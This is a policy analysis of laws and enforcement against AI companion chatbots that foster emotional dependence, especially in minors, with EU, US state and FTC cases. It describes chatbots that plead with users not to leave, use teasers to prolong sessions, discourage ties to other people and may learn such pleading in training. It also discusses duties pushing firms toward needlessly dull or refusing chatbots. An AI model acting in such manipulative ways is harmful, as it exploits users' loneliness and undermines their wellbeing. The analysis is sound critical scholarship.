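Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whether or not they use a manipulative technique. This helps Nora because of her age, although the enforcer would still have to prove distorted behaviour and significant harm. It helps a lonely man of 45 much less, because loneliness is not on the list and the Act's examples of a vulnerable situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

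The ban has drawn criticism for these gaps. In *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC refers to the Act's "feeble safeguards" against manipulation and dependence. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, also considers existing EU regulation insufficient for AI companions and wants the planned Digital Fairness Act to fill the gap.

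### The proposed KIDS Act: when does attachment become dependence?

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, dated 17 September 2026, sets out a more direct test for children. The Commission has invited comments on it, and the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on a text before it became law. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act proposals are the first EU bills to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

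Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Their providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Unlike under Article 5 of the AI Act, the enforcer would not have to identify a manipulative technique, a distorted decision or any harm beyond the dependence itself. Nora's chatbot says it missed her, so it clearly simulates a relationship, and the dispute would be about whether it was likely to make her dependent.

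The Commission also announced the proposal in stronger terms than the article uses. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. Roeingh reads Article 14 as restricting the design choices that can turn companionship into dependence, while leaving companionship legal. A company that followed Virkkunen's description would remove the friendly character, but under the article it might keep the character and remove only the pleas and teasers.

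A duty defined by its outcome is hard to write partly because no single message need look harmful. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, promises always to be there, and invites them to come back when they feel misunderstood. Any of these remarks might be kind, but repeated for months, they may lead the child to rely on the chatbot in place of other people. Roeingh's warning signs include a companion that acts hurt when the child says goodbye, claims that nobody could replace it, or discourages the child from spending time with other people. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

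Psychologists disagree about whether "dependence" is the right word. Fraser and colleagues point out that people do not usually apply it to comparable human relationships. A girl who rings her best friend every night and feels lost when the friend goes on holiday does not seem to have a problem. But Fraser and colleagues also cite extensive research showing that repeated social stimulation activates the brain's reward mechanisms, so losing it can have real effects. When the nightly conversations are with a chatbot, a company also earns money from them.

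The drafter must also choose what "likely" means. A warm chatbot passes easily if the word means that a given child will probably become dependent, but almost every warm chatbot fails if it means that the design will probably make some children dependent. In the four-week British experiment with warm and cold chatbots, one extra person in every 23 showed an early sign of dependence when the chatbot was warm. At that rate, an app with a million users would produce this sign in about 43,000 people who would not otherwise have shown it. For warm chatbots used for emotional topics, the rate was one in 11, or about 91,000 people per million users. The experiment studied only adults, so the true figures for children could be higher or lower.

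A drafter could avoid both extremes by comparing designs:

> A provider shall not offer minors a chatbot whose design makes them substantially more likely to struggle to cut down their use, or to withdraw from other people, than a comparable design would.

An enforcer could compare Nora's chatbot with a version that says a plain goodbye, instead of having to decide how much attachment is too much. The company would probably dispute what counts as "comparable", perhaps by pointing to a rival chatbot that encourages even more attachment, so the law might have to require a comparison with a version of the company's own product.

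Roeingh sees a gap in Article 14 because it does not expressly cover training, where much of a chatbot's warmth and agreeableness originates. The gap may matter less than it seems, because the article covers the system's behaviour whatever its source. A provider that could not stop the pleas with new instructions would have to retrain the model or stop offering it to minors.

Article 14 adds specific requirements to its outcome standard. Providers would have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though the smallest firms would be exempt from the monitoring. A social network or game with a built-in chatbot could not switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Parents would also control children's access, but this safeguard may be weak, judging by a French survey described in Galissaire's *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU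 Kids Act* (2026). Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but parents put the figure at 26%.

### Memory as a cause of attachment and a safety tool

In addition to this outcome standard, the proposal has a feature-level rule on memory. Article 14(1)(b) would stop a chatbot from using by default what it learned in a minor's earlier conversations or any analysis of them. Roeingh cites the Commission's reasoning in Recital 32 that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

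Roeingh thinks this restriction targets memory, one of the features that make a relationship with a chatbot feel continuous. But memory can also protect children. If a boy mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, a chatbot that doesn't remember them the next day may misunderstand him when he says "I'm fine now". The proposal therefore allows a chatbot to use earlier conversations when safety requires it. New York's twelve-hour limit has no such exception, so a chatbot might warn the child with the peanut allergy in Paris but not in Buffalo.

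The exception may be hard to use. To bring up a disclosure later, the software has to either flag it as important when the user makes it or store every conversation and search them afterwards. A remark about giving away a guitar may look harmless at first and alarming a few days later. But a provider that keeps every conversation will hold the same store of sensitive information that worries the Commission.

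The memory rule also makes it harder to meet the accompanying duty to avoid dependence, which shows up as a pattern across many conversations. A provider might be able to study old conversations to monitor its product, because the rule concerns their use in later chats. But unless avoiding dependence counts as "safety", the chatbot would have to treat Nora as a new user on her hundredth night, and could not suggest that she ring one of the friends she used to talk about.

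How much a drafter should care about this conflict depends on the purpose of the memory rule. The British experiment, which studied only adults, gives little support for the rule as a way to reduce attachment. The privacy case for the rule does not depend on attachment, but a drafter mainly worried about privacy could instead limit how long providers keep conversations and whether they may use them for advertising, and leave the chatbot able to remember an allergy.

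### Connecticut: what a chatbot is capable of

Tobey and colleagues explain that Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This test is unusual, and the list of harmful interactions is longer than those in other state laws. It includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

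An enforcer does not have to prove that a harmful interaction took place. Capability is also easy to prove for a language model, which can produce almost any text if someone pushes it hard enough. A chatbot that breaks a rule once in 10,000 replies is capable of breaking it. Liability therefore depends almost entirely on what a company could reasonably foresee. It could certainly foresee an ordinary teenager saying goodbye. It is less clear whether it should foresee a teenager who spends an hour coaxing the chatbot out of its safe behaviour, though teenagers are known to do this.

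This legal test could discourage companies from testing carefully. If Nora's company tries 50,000 conversations and finds three in which the chatbot tells a child to avoid adults, it has produced evidence that the chatbot can do this and that the behaviour was foreseeable. A company that runs no tests has no such evidence on file. Courts can reduce this problem by reading "reasonably foreseeable" as what a competent company would have known, so that ignorance is no defence. They could also refuse to treat a rare failure as proof against a company that found and fixed it, but the wording quoted by Tobey and colleagues does not guarantee that.

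If courts read the test strictly, few companies could offer minors any companion built on a large language model without risking liability. The law would then work much like an age limit. Some legislators may want that result, but a plain age limit would be easier to understand and debate.

### Colorado: reasonable measures

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, also due to take effect in 2027, focuses on the precautions companies take. For sexually explicit content, companies must take "technically feasible measures", which suggests that they must do whatever current technology allows. For emotional harm, they need only take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from "formulating, structuring, or optimizing" a reply to a minor that "simulates emotional dependence" or isolation from real-world support.

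The wording fits Nora's case badly. A chatbot simulates dependence when it acts as if it needs the user, as in "I exist solely for you, remember?" Nora's dependence is real, and the teasers that help sustain it don't simulate dependence. A court might read the phrase more broadly given the law's purpose, but a drafter who wants to protect users from becoming dependent should still say so directly, for example by requiring reasonable measures against replies "that encourage emotional dependence".

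The Colorado Attorney General published proposed rules on 11 August 2026 to explain what counts as reasonable. According to Tobey and colleagues, the factors include whether safeguards were available, how well they worked, and how effectively the company tested for, monitored, fixed and documented problems. The rules were still a proposal in September, with public comments due by 26 October, and the factors have no legal force unless the Attorney General adopts them in final rules.

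Suppose a company checks 10,000 goodbyes and finds that its chatbot pleaded with the user in 300 of them. It retrains the model, finds 20 pleas in the next 10,000, and keeps records of both checks. Under these factors, the company has a good defence even though its chatbot still makes banned replies. Nora's company may have fewer pleas per user and still lose, because it never checked.

This approach rewards companies for testing, whereas Connecticut's may penalise them for it. But a company can do everything on the list and still have dependent users. Tobey and colleagues note that many of the factors match what corporate AI governance programmes already recommend, so they will be familiar to large companies with compliance departments but harder for a two-person start-up to meet, even if its chatbot is safer.

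Some proposals go further and regulate only the process. The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill introduced in June, would require chatbot providers to build in child safety, offer parental settings and undergo independent audits. ChatGPT already faces similar rules in Europe, where the Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. Four months after that date, OpenAI has to assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks, pay for yearly audits and open internal data to approved researchers.

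The designation applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so these duties do not cover a small app, even if all its users are emotionally attached to it. OpenAI also chooses its own auditor. A search engine is an odd legal category for a product that people confide in. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that services have changed a great deal since lawmakers wrote the definitions that the Commission applied.

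### An open-ended duty of care

Australia's online safety code for "designated internet services" is the strongest existing regime that Fraser and colleagues examined. Industry drafted the code, and the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, approved it and enforces it with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. Providers of AI systems must have qualified staff write an assessment of the risk that their product will generate material such as pornography, self-harm content or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, they must check users' ages and control access. If it is medium, they can choose between safeguards and age checks. They must also handle complaints, employ trust and safety staff and report every year.

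The code also places duties on platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. They must require their customers to follow the code, which brings in developers the regulator might never find on its own.

Almost none of this would help Nora, because the code is mainly about harmful content and her chatbot has produced none. The company could assess its risks honestly, find little chance of pornography or self-harm material, and never consider how two hours a night with the chatbot affect her. Fraser and colleagues see room for improvement within the code, since it lets the regulator issue guidance on how companies assess risk, which could include unhealthy relationships. They disclose that one of the three holds an honorary advisory role with the eSafety Commissioner, and this familiarity may partly explain their generally favourable view.

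Fraser and colleagues say regulation lacks a general duty on providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They base this argument on the power companies have over users. Companies are investing billions in products that earn money from closeness, and a company that controls millions of people's intimate conversations can influence what those people expect from friendship. Many areas of law, including employment and consumer law, already place duties on people who profit from others' reliance. Fraser and colleagues argue that a list of specific risks cannot replace such a duty because the harm comes from the relationship and the business model as a whole.

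Their proposal joins two duties that a drafter should keep apart. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harm, while a duty of loyalty forbids it to put its own interests before the user's. Suppose Nora's company compared two versions of its goodbye and kept the teaser because users stayed longer. If nobody could show foreseeable harm, the company might satisfy a duty of care. It would have much more trouble satisfying a duty of loyalty, because its own records show that it chose the teaser for its own benefit. An enforcer would need to obtain those records, but not to prove that Nora became dependent.

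Legal scholars have already debated a duty of loyalty in privacy law. Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) argues that online companies that hold personal data should owe people duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen reply, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), that such a duty conflicts with what managers owe to shareholders when the company's profits depend on using that data. The conflict is at least as strong for companion apps. A doctor paid by the visit has an interest in keeping patients ill, but professional rules and other income limit the temptation. A company that sells only time with a chatbot would have to act against its main source of income. "Best interests" would also be difficult to apply to an adult who wants a chatbot to play a jealous lover.

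### The case against outcome standards

The most common objection from companies is that the wording is vague. Nora's company could read most of the laws and proposals above and still not know whether its chatbot may say "I missed you". ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) recommends clear definitions with exemptions and advises against restricting content. In the United States, vagueness can also make a law unconstitutional. Courts can strike down a law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, and they are stricter when the law affects speech.

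Defenders can reply that a regulator can fill in the details of a broad duty later. Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect minors, which gives a company very little guidance. In July 2025, the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on it, with specific measures such as making minors' accounts private by default (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Regulators can revise guidelines faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But these guidelines came more than a year after the duty began to apply, and a chatbot company might release several new models in that time.

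Guidance also tends to turn into the law. Fraser and colleagues describe how the United Kingdom set out to create a broad duty of care for online platforms but, under pressure for certainty, passed what amounted to a set of fairly specific rules. Companies that follow the rules are protected from liability, so a company could be protected even if it knew that its users were becoming dependent. Fraser and colleagues want regulators and industry to develop guidance together, but they don't think a completed checklist should prove that a company has met its duty. They would rely on familiar legal ideas such as reasonableness to set limits. This gives companies less certainty than they want, and Fraser and colleagues leave the details of how such a duty would work to later research.

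A more serious objection is that there is no agreed way to measure dependence. The French survey that Galissaire describes covered 970 people aged 11 to 17, and 92% of those who used generative AI said they spent more time than they would like on at least one tool. The share was 59% for users of AI companions and 45% for users of general-purpose AI. If wanting to use a chatbot less were a sign of dependence, an enforcer could accuse almost any provider. Galissaire warns against treating the figures as evidence of addiction. In the same survey, 50% of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers, but unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

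A company can measure narrower behaviour, such as how often users return within minutes of saying goodbye, how often they say they want to stop, and how often the chatbot discourages them from seeing other people. None of these counts measures dependence, but together they could show whether one version of a product is worse than another, which is all the comparative clause would require. A company could still improve the numbers without helping anyone, so the law should not fix the list of measures permanently.

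Hindsight is more of a problem for courts than for drafters. After a death, a judge or jury reads the messages knowing the outcome, so an ambiguous remark about being tired looks like an obvious warning. Colorado's proposed factors would partly address this by directing attention to what the company tested and knew. A company that had never heard of a user forming a dangerous attachment had some excuse in 2022, but after the Setzer and Raine cases, any provider would struggle to call the risk unforeseeable.

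Hindsight also makes it easy to forget how many false alarms a company would face. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 99% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For every 100,000 users, it would correctly flag about 149 and wrongly flag about 999, so nearly seven in eight alerts would be false. A company that feared a lawsuit over any missed sign might treat every alert as an emergency. OpenAI has developed measures that include switching distressed users to a less emotional model and alerting parents. Each may help a child in danger, but a teenager writing a sad short story may find that the chatbot's replies suddenly turn cold or that a parent has received an alarming message.

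This is the most practical form of the objection that outcome standards make firms too cautious. The easiest way for Nora's company to avoid creating dependence is to make its chatbot dull or refuse all minors, and children who used it for harmless comfort would then lose that comfort. A dull chatbot also loses customers, and companion apps have so far shown few signs of excessive restraint, but a legal duty could suddenly make restraint the cheaper choice.

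Sudden restraint has its own victims. When OpenAI made ChatGPT less emotional, users protested and some reported a sense of loss, and Replika had a similar experience when it tried to reduce overdependence, according to Fraser and colleagues. They want restrictions to come in gradually and with adequate notice. A drafter could write that into the duty:

> A provider that makes a chatbot substantially less personal shall give existing users notice and introduce the change gradually, unless a delay would put users at risk of serious harm.

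Nora now has fewer people to turn to, so how the company changes her chatbot could matter as much as the change itself.

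## How general standards against dark patterns have been enforced

Nobody has yet enforced most of the duties that might protect Nora, but regulators have long used older, equally open-ended laws against websites, games and shopping apps. These laws, called general clauses, are broad prohibitions, such as a ban on unfair practices, that agencies and courts apply case by case.

### Deception, unfairness and simple cancellation in the United States

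Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, treats unfairness and deception as separate tests.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. If a company aims a practice at children, the FTC considers how an ordinary child would understand it.

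Under the test Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the harm. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, but the FTC wrote in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that emotional harm will not ordinarily be enough.

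That makes Nora's case difficult, because when her chatbot hints at goodbye that it has more to tell her, she stays and it tells her something. The hint is hard to call false, even if the model made up the "something" on the spot. To argue unfairness, the FTC could point to lost time. If each teaser keeps a user for the 82 extra seconds that De Freitas and colleagues measured, a million teasers a day would take almost 23,000 hours of users' time. The company would answer that Nora could have closed the app. Her lost sleep would be a better argument, because it is an injury to her health, but the FTC would have to trace it to the design.

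Section 5 also gives the FTC limited power to obtain money from companies. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first breach, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its practice of going straight to federal court for refunds under the FTC Act. Narrower laws provide some of the missing remedies. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires a company that sells subscriptions online to disclose the terms before it takes billing details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. Breaches can bring civil penalties. The Act does not specify how many clicks cancelling may take, so the cancellation duty works as an outcome standard for one kind of transaction.

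### The average consumer and the online platform in Europe

The EU's general clause is in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence, roughly the care that consumers can expect from an honest trader, and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The test for distortion is almost the same as the one in the AI Act's ban on manipulation, except that the Directive does not require significant harm.

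In EU consumer law, the average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". In the 2024 *Compass Banca* case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. If a trader can foresee that a practice will affect a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, such as children, the practice is judged by its effect on the average member of that group.

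The clause covers only decisions connected with a transaction. In 2021 guidance, the European Commission counted the decision to keep using a service, for instance by scrolling further through a feed, as one of these. If a court agreed, it could treat Nora's decision to stay after a teaser the same way, and the goodbye experiments would then be useful evidence.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act goes beyond transactions. It forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its wording fits a pleading chatbot very well, but the exclusions remove most of that coverage. The article does not apply to practices that the 2005 Directive or the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already covers, and it exempts most small firms. It also applies only to platforms, which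 spread their users' content to the public, so a private chat with a companion probably falls outside it. ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine does not bring it under Article 25, which belongs to the part of the Act written for platforms.

### Fortnite's purchase buttons

Epic Games' Fortnite is free to play and makes money by selling costumes and other virtual items. The FTC alleged that Epic's inconsistent button layout made players buy things by accident. One press could trigger a charge while a player was waking the game from sleep mode, waiting for a screen to load or previewing an item. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

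In December 2022 Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds and a further $275 million penalty under a children's privacy law. The FTC brought the purchase claims under the unfairness test, which suited them because the unwanted charges injured players, players could not avoid charges they did not expect, and accidental purchases benefited only Epic.

The FTC's account of what Epic knew made it hard to believe that the screens were just clumsily designed, as they might have seemed on their own. The agency cited more than a million user complaints and repeated warnings from employees, and alleged that Epic had used internal tests to make its cancellation and refund features harder to find.

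Another claim in the case is more relevant to companion chatbots. The FTC argued that it was unfair to leave live voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers, because strangers used it to bully, threaten and harass them. The injury was not financial, and no American list of banned designs had named this default setting. Epic settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

### Amazon's "Iliad"

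The FTC began investigating Amazon's Prime subscription in 2021 and sued in June 2023. According to the FTC, customers could join in one or two clicks but needed six to cancel online, over four pages with fifteen options. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. The FTC also objected to the checkout, where, Fortune (2025) reports, some buttons that completed a purchase were not clearly labeled as also starting a subscription.

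Amazon replied that its designs met or exceeded industry standards and were clear to most customers. Its own documents made that hard to defend. Employees had described unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". The FTC uncovered such remarks in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). Another firm, Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025), describes the FTC's allegation that staff asked executives to fix the accidental sign-ups, and that the executives refused because it would cost the company money.

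Amazon also argued that the 2010 law was too vague to give it fair notice. Judge John Chun rejected this in 2024 and let the case continue. In September 2025, shortly before trial, he ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details during sign-up before disclosing Prime's terms. He also ruled that two executives could be personally liable for any violations proven at trial, according to Value Added Resource's *Amazon, FTC Agree To $2.5B Settlement In Prime "Dark Patterns" Lawsuit*.

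Amazon settled three days into the trial (Katten, *FTC’s Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement Highlights Ongoing Focus on “Dark Patterns”*, 2025), so the jury never decided whether six clicks were "simple". Amazon agreed to $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion penalty (JURIST, *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B*), and to make Prime easier to leave. The judge's ruling on billing details rested on the order of the screens, which is almost a feature-level question.

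### A paid badge and a countdown clock

In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X (formerly Twitter). The blue checkmark beside an account's name had once meant that Twitter had confirmed who was behind it. X began selling the mark to subscribers without any meaningful check, and the Commission found that this deceived users about which accounts were genuine. The fine also covered X's advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers access to data. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier, and X has challenged the decision in court.

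The Commission had examined internal documents, but it needed them less than the FTC did because anyone could buy a badge and see that X did not ask for proof of identity. Enforcers of a chatbot law could similarly use one conversation to prove that a chatbot had falsely claimed to be human, without knowing why the model made the claim.

In May 2024 the Dutch consumer authority, ACM, fined Epic €1.125 million over Fortnite's item shop. Part of the fine was for phrases such as "Buy now" aimed at children, which are on the EU's blacklist of practices that are always unlawful. For the rest, ACM relied on a broader standard. Items disappeared from the shop after a short time, and countdown clocks added to the pressure to buy, even though some items stayed on sale after the clock ran out. ACM judged the clocks by their effect on children, whom it treated as vulnerable consumers, although many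 of Fortnite's players were adults who might not have been swayed by a countdown.

### Speed, deterrence and new designs

| Case | Design at issue | Time taken | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Epic | Accidental purchases | Over five years after Fortnite's launch | $245 million in refunds |
| FTC and Amazon | Prime sign-up and cancellation | Over four years from the start of the investigation | $2.5 billion |
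| Commission and X | Paid "verified" badge | Two years from the formal opening | €120 million for three breaches |
| ACM and Epic | "Buy now" and countdown clocks | Almost seven years after Fortnite's launch | €1.125 million |

These cases are slow compared with the pace of chatbot development. The FTC sued Amazon three months after GPT-4 was released, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the case ended. A regulator that took as long over a chatbot that pleads with users might win a judgment about a model that was no longer available. The delay matters less if the order also covers later products, and an investigation can lead a company to change a design before the investigation ends. Amazon simplified its Prime cancellation process in April 2023, two months before the FTC sued.

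The sums look smaller next to the companies' revenue. Amazon's $2.5 billion equals about three weeks of its 2024 subscription sales. Fortnite earned more than $9 billion in 2018 and 2019, so the refunds for accidental purchases came to less than 3% of that. A columnist in Fortune (2025) argued that a jury verdict against Amazon and the publicity around it would probably have had more impact than a settlement. The threat to hold executives personally liable may matter more than the corporate penalty, since an executive cannot treat personal liability as a business expense.

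There is some evidence that deterrence has been weak. In early 2024, after the Epic settlement, the FTC and consumer agencies from other countries reviewed 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. Nearly 76% used at least one possible dark pattern. The review cannot show how common these designs would have been without enforcement, and the agencies did not decide whether any of them were illegal.

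Standards did better at reaching unfamiliar designs. A button that charges people during a loading screen and a badge whose meaning changes would not have been obvious entries on a list of banned designs. The American general clause has also reached software that simulated personal interest in its users. In 2014 the FTC settled with JDI Dating, an English company whose dating sites sent new members messages from invented profiles it called "virtual cupids". Members had to pay to reply. In 2024 the FTC and a Los Angeles prosecutor reached a $5 million settlement with NGL, an anonymous messaging app that had sent users computer-generated messages made to look as if they came from people they knew.

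Both companies deceived people about whether a human had written to them. A companion app that sends "I missed you" does something very similar, but it has already told its users that they are talking to a machine. Most chatbot laws start by requiring this notice, which makes the deception test much weaker against such apps. An enforcer would have to argue that an app can still mislead people about whether it has feelings, even when they know it is a machine.

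### Do companies know where the line is?

Critics argue that standards this broad leave companies unable to tell in advance which designs are lawful. In *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*, a master's thesis on EU law, Jakubek (2026) argues that every interface steers people somehow, because something has to be at the top of the page. Companies cannot avoid influencing users, so they need to know how much influence is too much. Jakubek finds the law unclear on this in several places, including the meanings of "professional diligence" and "average consumer" and the boundary between the 2005 Directive and Article 25. She calls the result bad for both sides, since consumers remain exposed and businesses cannot tell exactly what their obligations are.

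In *Harmful Online Choice Architecture*, a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Busch and Fletcher (2024) find overlap and inconsistency across a growing number of EU laws. A pop-up offering a discount to someone about to cancel a subscription may help one customer and annoy another, and Busch and Fletcher doubt that anyone can reliably weigh the two effects. The same difficulty arises when a chatbot expresses sadness as a user says goodbye.

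Busch and Fletcher advise against limiting the law to intentional harm or to deception, and they do not call for a retreat to narrow bans. They want companies to test how designs affect behaviour, and regulators to be able to see the results. The project's supporters included Amazon and TikTok, along with the British and French media regulators. Giving regulators test results hardly serves Amazon's interests, which is a reason to take the recommendation seriously.

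Defenders of general standards can answer that the companies in the leading cases were not confused. Amazon's own staff had complained about accidental sign-ups, and Epic had heard from a million customers. Companies also tend to object that a standard is vague only after a regulator acts. This answer works for the worst cases but is much weaker for a small developer that wants to know whether its chatbot may say "I'm proud of you". Such a developer needs decided cases, and there are few. Epic, JDI Dating and NGL all settled, as did Amazon before the jury could reach the hardest question. In Kaplow's model, a standard becomes cheaper to apply as courts explain it, but settlements provide little explanation.

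Internal evidence may also be harder to find for chatbots, because a model can learn in training to plead with users not to leave, even if no one at the company wrote about it. The closest substitute would be the company's comparison of model versions, if it kept one showing that users stayed longer with the version that pleaded.

### The FTC turns to companion chatbots

The FTC has begun to collect that kind of information. In September 2025 it voted 3-0 to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, make money from engagement, and use what people tell the chatbots. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak mentioned reports that employees had warned their companies about deploying companions without doing enough to protect young users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes AI ‘friendship’ chatbots for risks to kids*.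 If those warnings exist in writing, they would be comparable to the memos in the Amazon case.

The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse anyone in them of breaking the law. By early December 2026, it had no publicly known lawsuit arising from them. Advocacy groups had also asked the agency in January 2025 to investigate Replika for deceptive advertising and a design that encouraged emotional dependence, but such complaints do not oblige it to act.

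In October 2026 the FTC went further and issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) ties them to wider worries about advanced AI, so they may yield no evidence about companionship. International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing material and internal documents. An agency would need these materials for a deception case, to compare what a company advertised with what its staff knew.

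The reach of Section 5 depends partly on who runs the FTC. In December 2025 the agency cancelled its own order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews. It reasoned that banning a tool because someone might misuse it "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers", as quoted by Mondaq. In July 2026, however, it proposed a much broader reading of deception. Under the proposal, developers would probably be advertising falsely if they steered a model's answers towards aims that users did not expect, unless they clearly disclosed it.

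The proposal concerns accuracy, but its logic would also apply to a companion that a company had tuned to prolong conversations without telling users. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the FTC has identified no deceived consumer and that shaping a model's answers is editing, which the First Amendment protects. He gives the example of a Catholic chatbot that openly advertises its religious outlook and also promises the truth. The FTC might find the disclosure confusing and treat the chatbot's Catholic outlook as false advertising. A more practical weakness for companions is that a company could comply by adding a sentence about engagement to its notices. This may do little for users, since an AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had no meaningful effect on people who already knew what they were talking to.

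### State attorneys general

American states have moved faster than the FTC, using their own consumer laws, many of which copy Section 5. Kentucky sued Character.AI's owner and its two founders on 8 January 2026. It alleges that the company marketed the product as safe for young people while exposing minors to sexual content, self-harm material and manipulation, and that some characters presented themselves as therapists and doctors. The state seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) found no court ruling on the allegations.

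Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a separate suit by Texas, which alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. The eight states worked together, and their complaints share long identical passages, but each filed in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states point to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app, and to whistleblowers who said it tested new models too little.

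The plaintiffs in these cases cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent, but these features are not central to their claims. This approach is sensible because a false safety claim is easier to prove than dependence, but it limits what a victory would achieve. OpenAI could satisfy a court by advertising more carefully, without changing the chatbot's manner. Florida has asked for a stronger remedy, an order that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

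Bankruptcy can also limit enforcement. Character.AI's owner filed for it on 12 October 2026, before Kentucky's case had produced a ruling. American bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue such a suit, but the state cannot simply collect its penalty ahead of other creditors. Two days after the filing, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reports that these include effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, and limits on training models with users' conversations. The attorneys general cite 2.1 million American accounts whose holders had declared they were under 18.

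Character.AI had already restricted some chatbot features for minors, but the states worry that a new owner could reverse those restrictions because they were voluntary, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states began investigating after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's death and found potential violations of consumer and privacy law. After two years, the investigation had not produced a binding order that would pass to the buyer. The sale gave the states a new chance to ask for one.

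### Italy's action against Replika

The quickest intervention against a companion app came from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. It opened an investigation into Replika after press reports, and on 2 February 2023 it temporarily barred the app's owner, Luka, from processing Italian users' data. Luka then blocked access from Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) records the concerns behind the order, which included replies unsuitable for children and emotionally fragile people.

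Luka changed the product within two months. In March it told the authority that it had added an age gate and limited sexual conversations to people who had been users on 1 February. In June it offered to end sexual conversations for everyone in Italy and to provide a free version and a paid romantic one. It presented the payment card as an extra age check. The attempt to protect minors thus gave Luka a regulatory reason to charge for the romantic version.

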